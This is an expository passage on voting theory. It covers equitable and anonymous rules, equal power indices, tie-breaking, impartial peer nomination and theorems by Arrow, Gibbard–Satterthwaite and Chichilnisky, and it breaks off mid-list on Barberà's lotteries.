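A rule is k-equitable if, for any two ordered lists of k voters, the voters can be relabelled so that the first list becomes the second, in order, without ever changing the outcome. Equity is the case k = 1, and anonymity is the case k = n, where n is the number of voters. The county rule is not 2-equitable, because no such relabelling sends two voters from the same county to two voters from different counties.

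For most electorate sizes, 2-equity is enough to bring back majority rule, because only two collections of harmless relabellings can satisfy it. One contains all relabellings, which is anonymity. The other contains only the even ones, those made up of an even number of swaps. With four or more voters, the second case reduces to the first. There are only three possible reports, so some two voters must make the same one, and swapping them leaves the profile unchanged. Adding that swap to an odd relabelling makes it even without changing its effect. Every relabelling is then harmless, and by May's theorem the only neutral and positively responsive rule is majority.

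"Most" here means that the share of exceptional sizes tends to zero. The proof's bound on that share falls slowly. For large N, it allows up to 3N/log N exceptions among the sizes up to N, which is still about a fifth of them at one million. Seven is an exception. Suppose voters 1 to 7 are placed on seven lists of three: 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713. Any two voters share exactly one list, and any two lists share exactly one voter. If all the voters on a list agree, they win. When nobody is indifferent, some list always agrees, so the rule never returns a tie. Three voters defeat the other four if the three form a list, as 7 of the 35 possible trios do. This rule is 2-equitable, and its winning coalitions are as small as the √n limit allows.

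With k = 6 there are no exceptions, and k = 4 suffices for more than 24 voters. These results rest on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of papers. According to Harper's *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026), a complete computer-checked version of the proof appeared in October 2026.

### Equal power

A weaker standard requires only that every voter have the same influence on the result, whatever their role. Two indices measure this influence for rules in which nobody is indifferent and there are no ties. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter's ballot decides the outcome when all the others vote by tossing a coin. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that a voter turns a coalition from losing to winning when voters join it one by one in random order.

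In a committee of four where Ada has the casting vote, a site wins with Ada's support and one other vote, or with the votes of all three others. Ada's Banzhaf index is 3/4 and each colleague's is 1/4, while their Shapley–Shubik indices are 1/2 and 1/6. The casting vote preserves anonymity among the other three. *Symmetric majority rules* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2018) shows that a committee with one such president always has a suitable majority rule for ranking any number of alternatives.

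Under an equitable rule all voters have equal indices, but a rule that gives all voters equal indices need not be equitable. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, give an example with nine voters and nine lists of four voters, any two of which overlap. If all the members of a list agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Each voter is on exactly four lists, which is enough to make both indices equal across voters. However, only one pair of voter 1's lists has no other member in common, while three pairs of voter 2's lists have none, so no relabelling that leaves the rule unchanged can send voter 1 to voter 2.

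### Even electorates without ties

Majority rule never ties when the number of voters is odd and no one is indifferent. With an even number, no anonymous and neutral rule can avoid ties, but rules that satisfy weaker forms of equality sometimes can. This is impossible with only two voters, because if Ada wants the harbour, Ben wants the park and the harbour wins, neutrality requires the park to win when they swap preferences, so Ada is a dictator.

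A rule can treat six voters alike without being fully anonymous. Dhar and colleagues describe one called Icos, which can be pictured with Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve sitting round a table in that order and Finn in the middle. An option with at least four votes wins. In a three-three tie, Finn's side wins if his two allies are neighbours at the table and loses otherwise. If Finn, Ada and Ben vote for the harbour and the others vote for the park, the harbour wins. If Ben and Cleo then exchange votes, Finn's allies are Ada and Cleo, who are not neighbours, so the park wins.

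Finn's position looks special only because of how the rule is drawn. Ten trios can win a three-three split, and each voter belongs to five of them. Swapping Finn with Ada while also swapping Cleo with Dan turns these ten trios into one another and never changes a result. Combined with turning the table, this swap can move any voter to any other voter's place, so the rule is equitable.

Counting winning groups shows why such rules are impossible when the number of voters, n, is a power of two. In an even split exactly one of the two halves wins, so half of all groups of size n/2 are winning. If the voters have equal roles, each must belong to the same number of winning groups of this size, which is a quarter of the number of ways to choose n/2 voters from n. For six voters this is 20/4 = 5, but for four it is 6/4 and for eight it is 70/4, which are not whole numbers. Dhar and colleagues show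 that the quarter is a whole number exactly when n is not a power of two.

A rule with equal Shapley–Shubik indices exists for every number of voters above 1 except the powers of two. For Banzhaf indices, the only exceptions are 2, 4 and 8. The Banzhaf index depends only on how many winning coalitions include a voter, regardless of the coalitions' sizes. With 16 or more voters, a voter who belongs to fewer winning coalitions of one size can make up the difference by belonging to more of another size.

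Equal roles are harder to achieve, and mathematicians do not yet know all the electorate sizes that allow them. *Homogeneous games. II* (Isbell, 1960) turned the question into one about permutations. Suppose a committee of four uses a rule without ties, and swapping Ada with Ben and Cleo with Dan never changes the result. If Ada and Cleo want the harbour and the other two want the park, the swap reverses everyone's vote, so neutrality requires the result to change, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any relabelling that moves every voter and returns everybody to their place after 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two repetitions. An equitable rule without ties exists for n voters exactly when some collection of relabellings, closed under combination, can send any voter to any other and includes none of this kind.

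Isbell conjectured that if one starts from any odd number of voters and keeps doubling it, then from some point on no such rule exists. Starting from 1, there is none for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Starting from 3, there is one for 6 voters but none for 12, 24, 48 and so on. *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces* (Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud, 2018) shows that such rules can survive more doublings from other odd numbers, and its results yield an equitable rule for 496 voters, which is 31 doubled four times. *Transitive Avoidance Games* (2016) collects two general families of voter numbers for which such rules exist, and the table includes them.

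| Number of voters | Equal roles | Equal Shapley–Shubik indices | Equal Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers above 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 4, 8 | no | no | no |
| 16, 32, 64, … | no | no | yes |
| 12, 24, 48, … | no | yes | yes |
| 6, 10, 14, … (twice an odd number above 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| 20, 28, 36, … (four times an odd number above 3) | yes | yes | yes |
| Other even numbers | no general answer | yes | yes |

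A jury of twelve is therefore the smallest body for which a rule without ties can give members equal power but none can give them equal roles. Harper lists the conjecture as open in November 2026. Halpenny proved it in 1991 for rules whose harmless relabellings preserve no division of the voters into equal blocks, which leaves rules with blocks, such as the counties.

### Whether equal roles are enough

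If nobody knows how anyone will vote, I think equal roles give each voter everything that anonymity does. Under any forecast that treats the voters alike, each has the same chance of deciding the result and of being on the winning side. Equal power indices guarantee less, because each index is based on one particular pattern of random voting. For example, if two of a county's three residents always vote together, the third never decides the county's result, even if all three have equal indices.

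Giving voters equivalent roles does not prevent manipulation if whoever assigns the roles has an idea of how people will vote. Suppose four of nine voters want the harbour and five want the park. The harbour wins if two counties each contain two of its supporters, which happens in 60 of the 280 possible maps. All 280 maps give every voter an equivalent role, yet whoever draws the map can choose the winner. Bartholdi and colleagues mention gerrymandering (drawing districts so as to favour one side) but treat manipulation as a separate matter from equity. The two are hard to separate because, by definition, under every rule that is not anonymous there is some profile at which reassigning the roles changes the outcome. Even under the 2-equitable rule for seven, somebody who knew the votes could put the three members of a minority on one list.

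A group that wants counties or cross-committees for other reasons can draw the assignment by lot. The harbour would then win with probability 60/280, or about 21 per cent, whichever four of the nine people supported it. The procedure as a whole would be anonymous in its probabilities, though the four would still sometimes defeat the five.

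## Requirements that anonymity makes impossible to meet

A committee with an even number of members that must choose between two sites without ties has to treat either its members or the sites unequally. With three or more alternatives, the same is true of many committees with an odd number of members. Anonymity also conflicts with other requirements, including that nobody's vote may affect their own chance of a prize and that small changes in preferences should cause only small changes in the outcome.

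### A single winner

Suppose Ada and Ben want different sites and then swap preferences. Anonymity requires the outcome to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to switch to the other site, so no resolute rule, which must always choose a single site, can satisfy both. The proof of May's theorem uses the same argument.

The same conflict between anonymity and neutrality arises with three members and three sites. Ada ranks harbour, park, station; Ben ranks park, station, harbour; Cleo ranks station, harbour, park. Suppose harbour is replaced by park, park by station and station by harbour in every ranking. Each member then has a colleague's old ranking, so the number of members with each ranking is unchanged. Anonymity therefore requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change, whichever site it is.

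If renaming the alternatives leaves the tally unchanged, an anonymous and neutral rule must keep the same winner, which is impossible if the renaming moves every alternative. Moulin worked out in 1983 when this happens for voters who rank all the alternatives without ties. As Xia (2022) reports in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists unless the number of alternatives is a sum of one or more divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1 and possibly repeated.

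Six voters and five alternatives fail the test because 5 = 2 + 3. One renaming of the alternatives swaps two of them and rotates the other three. Applying it repeatedly to any ranking gives six different rankings before the first one returns. If each voter holds a different one of these six, applying the renaming again only changes which voter holds which ranking, yet it moves all five alternatives.

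For the converse, take any profile and let g be the number of renamings of the alternatives that preserve its tally. Only the trivial renaming leaves a strict ranking unchanged, so the voters' rankings fall into sets of g rankings, each held by the same number of voters within a set. Hence g divides the number of voters. The alternatives fall into groups whose members these renamings turn into one another. The size of each group divides g, so it also divides the number of voters. If the number of alternatives is not a sum of divisors of the number of voters that are greater than 1, some group has only one member, and the rule can choose it without violating anonymity or neutrality.

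At 6 of the 36 profiles for two voters and three alternatives, every anonymous, neutral and resolute rule must choose the alternative that both voters rank last. Suppose Ada ranks harbour, park, station and Ben ranks park, harbour, station. Swapping the names of the harbour and the park leaves the tally unchanged, so a rule that chose one would also have to choose the other. A resolute rule chooses only one alternative, so it must choose the station.

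Moulin's stricter condition rules out such results. Bubboloni and Gori state it as gcd(n, m!) = 1 for n voters and m alternatives, which means that no number from 2 to m divides n. An example with a number of voters divisible by three shows why the condition is necessary. Three equal groups of voters rank the same three alternatives at the top, in rotated orders, and agree on the rest. Efficiency excludes everything below the top three, and the symmetry of the rotation prevents the rule from choosing any one of the top three.

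| Alternatives | No rule exists if the number of voters is divisible by | No efficient rule exists if it is divisible by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 5 |

The problem is worse when voters rank only some of the alternatives, as they often do. Xia's example is New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which 13 candidates qualified and each voter could rank up to five. Suppose each voter ranks just one candidate, and seven candidates get x votes each while the other six get y each. Rotating the seven among themselves and the six among themselves leaves the tally unchanged but moves every candidate. Any total of 30 or more voters can split in this way.

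Of anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness, resoluteness seems the natural condition to give up. At these profiles the votes contain no reason to prefer one alternative to another that the renaming puts in its place, and a random draw between them preserves anonymity and neutrality in the probabilities. If chance is unacceptable, it is better to give up neutrality where one alternative is the status quo, and anonymity where the committee already has a chair.

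### Breaking ties no more unfairly than necessary

Most committees break ties by a fixed convention, such as alphabetical order or the chair's preference. These conventions violate neutrality or anonymity more often than necessary. Suppose each voter's first choice gets one point, Ada ranks harbour, park, station, and Ben ranks park, station, harbour. The harbour and the park tie, and alphabetical order favours the harbour because of its name. But Ada ranks the park second, while Ben ranks the harbour last, so a committee could choose the park for a reason that doesn't depend on the options' names.

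Xia shows how to limit violations of anonymity and neutrality to profiles where they are unavoidable. The method starts with any anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties. It puts profiles that differ only in the names of voters or alternatives into the same class, and picks one representative from each class. If some tied alternative stays in place under every renaming that preserves the representative's tally, the method chooses it and carries the choice over to the rest of the class by renaming. The resulting rule satisfies anonymity and neutrality at every profile where any way of breaking the ties could, so it does at least as well as every other tie-breaking method, however likely the different profiles are.

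The number of classes grows too quickly to list the representatives in advance. Xia's method finds each representative as needed, by fixing a priority order on the alternatives and looking for the renaming that gives the tally the highest priority. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time when voters rank all the alternatives.

### Ranking all the alternatives

A department that is hiring may want to rank all its candidates, since its first choice could turn the job down. Anonymity and neutrality are harder to combine when a rule must produce a full ranking instead of a single winner. Any renaming that moves even two alternatives changes the ranking, so an anonymous and neutral rule exists only under the stricter condition, even if efficiency is not required. In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) look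 for strategy-proof rules that give up either anonymity or neutrality. They assume that agents want the collective ranking to be as close as possible to their own, and measure distance by the number of pairs of alternatives on which two rankings disagree.

Keeping neutrality and dropping anonymity leads to rules called semi-dictator rules. One agent's ranking becomes the collective ranking, except that other agents decide the order of certain neighbouring alternatives. Suppose Ada is the semi-dictator and ranks five candidates a, b, c, d, e. The rule lets Ben order her top two and her bottom two. If Ben's ranking is the reverse of hers, the result is b, a, c, e, d, which disagrees with Ada's ranking on two of the ten pairs and with Ben's on eight.

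The pairs that Ben decides must start at least three positions apart in Ada's ranking to prevent her from gaining by lying. If he ordered her first and second candidates and also her third and fourth, she could gain. Suppose Ada's ranking is a, b, c, d, e and Ben's is b, a, d, c, e. If she reports honestly, the collective ranking is the same as Ben's, which differs from hers on two pairs. If she reports a, c, b, d, e instead, Ben agrees with her report on both pairs that he now decides, so it becomes the collective ranking. It differs from her true ranking on only one pair.

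For two agents, Athanasoglou and colleagues prove that semi-dictator rules are the only neutral and strategy-proof rules that respect every comparison on which both agents agree. In larger groups, the agents other than the semi-dictator can settle each open pair by majority or by another system of winning coalitions. These rules keep the same properties, but they are not always the only rules that have them, and there is still no full description of all such rules.

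If neutrality is dropped instead, the remaining requirements can be met for three alternatives. One rule that meets them picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the agents' rankings and breaks ties by a suitably chosen fixed order. For four alternatives and two agents, a computer search found a rule that puts one alternative last at 300 of the 576 profiles and each of the others last at 92. Athanasoglou and colleagues suspected that no rule meets the remaining requirements in general, and *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* has since confirmed this for five or more alternatives and an even number of agents.

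Strategy-proofness therefore leaves most of the decision to the semi-dictator here. With five candidates, the others can settle at most two of the ten comparisons. Most departments would do better to accept a rule under which a member may sometimes gain by lying.

If strategy-proofness is not required, a small loss of anonymity can be enough to remove the impossibility. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and require anonymity only within each. A neutral rule that ranks m alternatives and follows sufficiently large majorities then exists exactly when no number from 2 to m divides the size of every subcommittee. Twelve jurors split into groups of five and seven can use such a rule to rank any number of alternatives. If the groups have three and nine members, a rule exists only for two alternatives, and if both have six, none exists even for two.

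### Prizes awarded by peers

Sometimes the voters are also the candidates, as when colleagues choose one of themselves for an award. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, suppose that everyone nominates one other person and cares only about winning. A rule is impartial if nobody's ballot ever affects whether they themselves win. Choosing the person with the most nominations is not impartial. If Ada nominates Ben, the two tie, and the tie-break favours Ben, Ada can win by switching her nomination to someone well behind. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes a field experiment in which employees did respond to this kind of incentive, marking down colleagues who were competing with them for a promotion and tending to be generous to those who were not.

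Holzman and Moulin call ballots anonymous if the winner depends only on how many nominations each person receives. This treats people alike as voters, though perhaps not as candidates. They prove that an impartial rule with anonymous ballots always gives the prize to the same person.

1. Suppose one nomination moves from Ben to Cleo. If Ada cast that ballot, impartiality requires that the move not affect whether she wins. With anonymous ballots it makes no difference who cast it, so nobody's move from Ben to Cleo can affect whether Ada wins. Whether she wins therefore depends only on her own total, and the same goes for everyone else.
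2. Suppose Ada wins when everybody has one nomination. By step 1, she wins whenever she has exactly one.
3. Suppose Ben wins at some other profile with b nominations. Some profile gives Ada one nomination and Ben b, and by steps 1 and 2 both would win it. This is impossible, so Ada always wins.

Rules that divide the voters into districts can avoid this result. In Holzman and Moulin's version, anyone nominated by a majority of their own district is a local winner. In the second step, the other voters' original ballots decide which local winner gets the prize. If there is no local winner, the prize goes to a default agent, whose ballot does not count in the first step. Nobody can affect whether they win, because people cannot nominate themselves and local winners' ballots do not count in the second step.

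Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan form one district, with Dan as the default, and Eve, Finn and Grace form the other. Ada, Cleo and Eve nominate Ben, and the other four nominate Eve. Ben and Eve are both local winners, and Eve beats Ben by three votes to two among the other five. If Ada and Grace exchange ballots, Ben and Eve each have as many nominations as before, but neither has a majority in their own district, so Dan wins with no nominations.

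Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule can both give the prize to anybody whom all the others nominate and never give it to somebody whom no one nominates. Under a rule with many districts, though, an award to somebody with no support is unlikely, because at least one district will probably have a local winner. Each person can also affect whether any other person wins, so influence is spread more evenly than under a rule with one powerful voter.

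A group that may leave the prize unawarded does not need districts. It can give the prize to anybody with more than half of the nominations and otherwise to nobody. This rule uses anonymous ballots, and it is impartial because nobody's vote changes their own total. A group that may award several prizes can use a rule that Olckers and Walsh call plurality with runners-up. Everyone with the highest number of nominations wins. If there is a single leader, anybody who is one nomination behind and nominated the leader also wins. Such a person could have tied with the leader by voting differently, and giving them a prize removes the incentive to do so.

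The requirement to award exactly one prize is therefore the natural condition to drop. If it has to stay and the rule cannot use chance, giving up anonymous ballots is reasonable, because a voter who could win the prize is not in the same position as an outsider. Holzman and Moulin themselves regard the conflict over unanimous verdicts as the more serious problem.

### Lotteries for the prize

Drawing one ballot at random and giving the prize to the person it names is impartial, since no ballot names its author. Mackenzie (2015), in *Symmetry and impartial lotteries*, gave the first characterisation of this rule, as the only impartial lottery with anonymous ballots that never gives the prize to anyone without nominations.

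The reason is that, as with a rule without chance, a person's probability of winning can depend only on how many nominations they receive. When a nomination moves from Ben to Cleo, his probability of winning must fall by as much as hers rises, because everybody else's stays the same. So every nomination adds the same amount to anyone's probability of winning. If people without nominations have no chance of winning, each of n ballots must add 1/n.

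This lottery can do badly. If one of a hundred people receives ten nominations and ninety others receive one each, the winner has only 1.9 nominations on average. Deterministic rules have an even weaker guarantee. According to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023), the most they can guarantee is 1/(n − 1) of the highest total.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) presents a lottery whose winner has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most popular person. It goes through people in random order, keeping a provisional winner. It counts each newcomer's nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out the provisional winner's ballot, so that a ballot counts only once the person who cast it can no longer win. The newcomer takes over if they have at least as many nominations as the provisional winner had from everyone placed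 before that winner.

If people may abstain, no impartial lottery can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the highest number anyone receives. Suppose Ada and Ben are the only candidates and nominate each other. One of them, say Ben, has at most an even chance of winning. If he withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires his chance to stay the same, although he is now the only person with any nominations. Olckers and Walsh report that the guarantee of Fischer and Klimm's lottery rises to two thirds when everybody must nominate exactly one person.

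The lottery treats people alike, because renaming everyone, both as voters and as candidates, moves the chances with the names. But its ballots are not anonymous, since the chances depend on who nominated whom as well as on the totals. This dependence is how it can guarantee more than six nominations on average in the example of the hundred people.

*Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gives such rules a forecast of who will receive the most nominations. Its rule selects up to k people. When k is large, the total nominations of those selected are close to the highest possible if the forecast is right, and at least about 63 per cent of the highest possible if it is wrong.

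### Choosing a point on a circle

Suppose Ada and Ben must choose a site for a café on a circular road around a lake. Each reports a favourite point, and a rule picks the site. The rule should be anonymous, choose their common favourite when they agree, and be continuous, so that a small change in a report never moves the café far. Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that no rule has all three properties.

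In the proof, Ben's report stays fixed while Ada's travels once round the lake. The outcome moves continuously and ends where it began, so it goes round a whole number of times, p, with circuits in the opposite direction counted as negative. The corresponding number when Ada's report stays fixed and Ben's travels once round is q.

1. If Ada's report travels round first and Ben's follows, the outcome makes p + q circuits.
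2. If the two reports travel round together, the number must be the same. One can change the first journey gradually into the second, and a whole number cannot change gradually.
3. When the reports travel together they always agree, so the outcome travels with them and makes one circuit. Hence p + q = 1.
4. Anonymity requires p = q, so 2p = 1, which no whole number satisfies.

With k agents the same reasoning gives kp = 1, so a larger group does not help.

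Without anonymity, p = 1 and q = 0 is possible. A dictatorship by Ada has these values, but so do some rules that give Ben influence. For example, the café could stand at Ada's favourite point, shifted towards Ben's by ten degrees times the sine of the angle between them. The shift is zero when the two points coincide or are exactly opposite, so the café never jumps from one side of Ada's point to the other. It also never stands more than ten degrees from where Ada wants it.

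The shape of the set of possible reports determines whether all three properties are compatible. Chichilnisky and Heal showed in 1983 that, for a broad class of connected sets, a suitable rule exists for every number of agents exactly when the set is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. A line or a disc is contractible, but a circle is not. If nobody wants the café on one stretch of the road, the remaining reports form an arc, and the rule can take their average along the arc.

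The result also covers preferences over goods. If two goods can each be desirable or undesirable, the direction of greatest improvement describes a simple preference, and this direction is a point on a circle. If everybody wants more of both, the possible directions fill only a quarter of the circle and averaging works again.

Where the whole circle is possible, continuity is the natural condition to give up. The rule that picks the midpoint of the shorter stretch of road between the two favourites is anonymous and picks any point they both favour. It jumps only when the favourites are opposite each other. If Ben's moves from 179 to 181 degrees away from Ada's, the café switches to the other side of the lake, but it is 89.5 degrees from each of their favourite points both before and after the switch, so neither is worse off.

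## Choosing among three or more alternatives

Majority rule between two alternatives treats all voters alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, but no resolute rule does both when three or more alternatives can win. Only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem or of Arrow's theorem, so adding non-dictatorship is enough to make the conditions incompatible. Anonymity is a much stronger requirement, but here it excludes nothing more. It starts to matter when another condition is relaxed, because many non-dictatorial rules that treat voters unequally then become possible.

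### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that, if voters may submit any ranking, every resolute, strategy-proof rule under which at least three alternatives can win is a dictatorship. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, state the theorem for unanimous rules, which choose any alternative that every voter ranks first. Every strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win is unanimous.

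The proof is short for two members, Ada and Ben, and three sites. Once Ada has reported, Ben's menu is the set of sites he can bring about by some report.

1. Ben always gets his favourite site on the menu, since otherwise he would gain by sending the report that produces it.
2. Ada's favourite, say the harbour, is always on the menu. The harbour wins at some profile. If Ben sends his report from that profile, Ada can obtain the harbour, so strategy-proofness requires that she also obtain it by reporting honestly.
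3. The menu depends only on Ada's favourite. Suppose two of her rankings put the harbour first, but the park is on the menu after only one of them. If Ben ranks the park first and the harbour second, he gets the park after that ranking and the harbour after the other, so Ada would gain by switching.
4. The menu contains either Ada's favourite alone or all three sites. Suppose it contained the harbour, her favourite, and the park but not the station. If Ben ranks station, park, harbour, the park wins. If Ada ranks the park last, she would do better to put the station first, because the station would then win.
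5. The menu has the same size whatever Ada's favourite is. Suppose it contained only the harbour when she put the harbour first, but all three sites when she put the park first. If she ranks park, harbour, station and Ben puts the station first, the station wins, and she would do better to put the harbour first.

If the menu always contains all three sites, Ben is a dictator. If it always contains only Ada's favourite, Ada is the dictator. The proof does not require the rule to treat Ada and Ben equally, so a rule that gives Ben only a little influence fails, as does one that gives him half.

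The proof relies on every ranking being possible. If all preferences are single-peaked on the same line, for example, choosing the median peak is anonymous and strategy-proof. With three alternatives, excluding a single ranking is enough to allow such a rule. Suppose no committee member would ever rank the harbour first, the park second and the station third. The committee can then choose the park if any member ranks it first, otherwise the station if any member ranks it first, and otherwise the harbour. Only a member with the excluded ranking could gain by lying, by voting for the park when the station would otherwise win.

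Berga, Moreno and Nicolò (2021), in *Undominated rules with three alternatives in an almost unrestricted domain*, prove that there is exactly one anonymous and strategy-proof rule under which any site can win and only first choices count. Without the anonymity requirement, dictatorships also qualify. The anonymous rule has a different drawback, since the park needs only one vote to win and the harbour needs all of them.

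### Arrow's theorem and oligarchies

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Voters may rank the alternatives in any way, with or without ties, and the rule must meet three conditions:

- Rationality: the collective ranking compares every pair of alternatives and is transitive, for ties as well as for strict preferences.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
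- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

With finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, only dictatorships meet these conditions. The social ranking always follows the dictator's strict preferences, though other voters may affect it when the dictator is indifferent. Comparing each pair by majority vote is anonymous and meets the last two conditions, but it can rank the harbour above the park, the park above the station and the station above the harbour.

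Frederic Schick proposed relaxing the first condition so that ties need not be transitive. A person may taste no difference between neighbouring amounts of sugar but still taste one between the extremes, so perhaps a committee's ties need not be transitive either. Gibbard (2014), *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, which circulated from 1969, showed that the remaining conditions still allow only what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. An oligarchy is a group such that x ranks above y if all its members strictly prefer x to y, and y cannot rank above x if even one of them does. If two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, the pair ties.

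*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) gives a proof that runs as follows when nobody is indifferent. A group is decisive if its members' shared preference always prevails.

1. By the weak Pareto principle the whole committee is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group G.
2. If a group ever prevails on one pair of alternatives while everybody else has the opposite preference, it is decisive on every pair. (This lemma also appears in proofs of Arrow's theorem.)
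3. Suppose some members of G prefer x to y, the others prefer y to x, and y ranks above x. Add a third alternative w. Those who prefer x rank x, w, y; the other members of G rank y, x, w; and everybody outside G puts w on top. By independence, y still ranks above x.
4. All members of G prefer x to w, so x ranks above w, and by transitivity y ranks above w too. But only the members of G who prefer y to x also prefer y to w. By step 2 they are decisive on their own, although G was the smallest decisive group.

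Arrow's theorem follows if ties must be transitive as well. Suppose Ada belongs to an oligarchy with at least one other member. She ranks harbour, park, station, and all the other members rank station, harbour, park. The harbour ties with the station and the station ties with the park, so the harbour must tie with the park. But every member prefers the harbour to the park, so the harbour must rank above it. The oligarchy can therefore have only one member.

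When nobody is indifferent, the membership of the oligarchy determines an oligarchic rule, so a committee of three has seven such rules. The table also gives the average share of pairs that each rule ranks without a tie if all rankings are equally likely and independent.

| Members of the oligarchy | Number of rules | Meets non-dictatorship | Anonymous | Pairs ranked without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
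| One | 3 | no | no | 100% |
| Two | 3 | yes | no | 50% |
| All three | 1 | yes | yes | 25% |

With n voters there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible oligarchies. Non-dictatorship excludes only the n that consist of a single voter, while anonymity excludes all but the one that includes every voter. Weymark points out that a larger oligarchy leaves more pairs without a strict ranking. With ten voters, the anonymous rule would strictly rank only one pair in 512 if each voter were equally likely to prefer either alternative, independently of the others.

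If voters may be indifferent, anonymity does not quite single out one rule. For any number k from 1 to n, a rule can rank x above y when nobody prefers y and at least k voters strictly prefer x. All these rules are anonymous, satisfy the weak Pareto principle and independence, and have transitive strict preferences. Amartya Sen obtained a unique rule in 1970 by strengthening the Pareto principle to require that x rank at least as high as y if nobody prefers y to x, and higher if somebody also strictly prefers x. Only the rule with k = 1, known as the Pareto extension rule, remains.

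Weymark proves a companion theorem in which the collective ranking may leave pairs unranked but must be transitive, ties included. Oligarchies appear again, except that a disagreement among the members now leaves a pair unranked instead of tied. With anonymity and the stronger Pareto principle, x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every voter likes x at least as much. "Unranked" describes two sites over which a committee is split more accurately than "tied" does, but the distinction makes little practical difference. When no voter is indifferent, both rules leave the same alternatives unbeaten, namely those that no other alternative beats in every voter's ranking. These include any site that even one member ranks first, so giving every voter an equal veto leaves most decisions unmade.

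### Drawing a ballot

A rule can also assign each alternative a probability of winning. Gibbard studied such rules in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), assuming that voters' rankings have no ties. He called a rule strategy-proof if lying never raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with the voter's ranking. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. Drawing a ballot at random and choosing its top alternative is a mixture of the first kind, and drawing two alternatives at random and deciding between them by majority vote is a mixture of the second.

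A rule is efficient if an alternative has no chance of winning when everybody ranks some other alternative above it. A mixture is efficient only if all its components are. A component that can choose only the harbour or the park fails when everybody ranks the station first. A component that uses only Ada's ballot must choose her favourite when everybody shares her ranking, and since it ignores the other ballots, it must always choose her favourite. With three or more alternatives, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is therefore a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and chooses that voter's favourite.

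These probabilities, or weights, can be anything that adds up to one. Suppose Ada's weight is 0.7, Ben's is 0.2 and Cleo's is 0.1.

| First choices of Ada, Ben and Cleo | Weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | Weights of one third each |
|---|---|---|
| harbour, park, station | harbour 70%, park 20%, station 10% | 33% each |
| harbour, park, park | harbour 70%, park 30% | harbour 33%, park 67% |
| park, harbour, park | harbour 20%, park 80% | harbour 33%, park 67% |
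| park, park, harbour | harbour 10%, park 90% | harbour 33%, park 67% |

In the last three rows, the harbour has one supporter. With unequal weights, its chance is 70, 20 or 10 per cent, depending on who that supporter is. Anonymity requires these chances to be equal. The same comparison works for any number of voters n, so each weight must be 1/n. Non-dictatorship excludes only rules that give one person the whole weight, so it would accept weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

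Gibbard called mixtures of the two sorts of rule "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, consider the version with equal weights much fairer than an ordinary dictatorship, but object that it leaves no room for compromise. If the three members have different favourites and a fourth site, the market, is everybody's second choice, the market never wins. Suppose each member values their favourite at 1, the market at 0.9 and the other sites at 0. Drawing a ballot then has an expected value of a third for each of them, while choosing the market would give each of them 0.9.

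One could require that, whatever the voters' utilities, no other lottery be better for everyone than the one the rule selects. Gibbard proved that only ordinary dictatorships satisfy both this requirement and strategy-proofness, so non-dictatorship is again enough for an impossibility. Equal weights in a random dictatorship give every voter the same chance of deciding the outcome, but the result may suit only one of them.

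The theorem does not extend unchanged to voters who may be indifferent. In Gibbard's example, a dictator has a "prime henchman" who chooses among the dictator's favourites when there are several. This rule is strategy-proof, but it is not a mixture of the simpler rules in the theorem, because the henchman's ballot counts only when the dictator reports more than one favourite. Putting the voters in a random order makes the rule anonymous. The resulting rule is called random serial dictatorship and is a standard way to assign indivisible objects.

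### Anonymous lotteries without efficiency

If one requires neutrality instead of efficiency, strategy-proofness and anonymity allow a larger family of rules, which Barberà described in 1979. As Brandt and colleagues present the theorem, every rule in the family is a mixture of two kinds of lottery.

- Point voting uses numbers a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₘ ≥ 0 that add up to 1/n. An alternative's probability is the sum over all voters of aᵣ, where r is its place in the voter's ranking.
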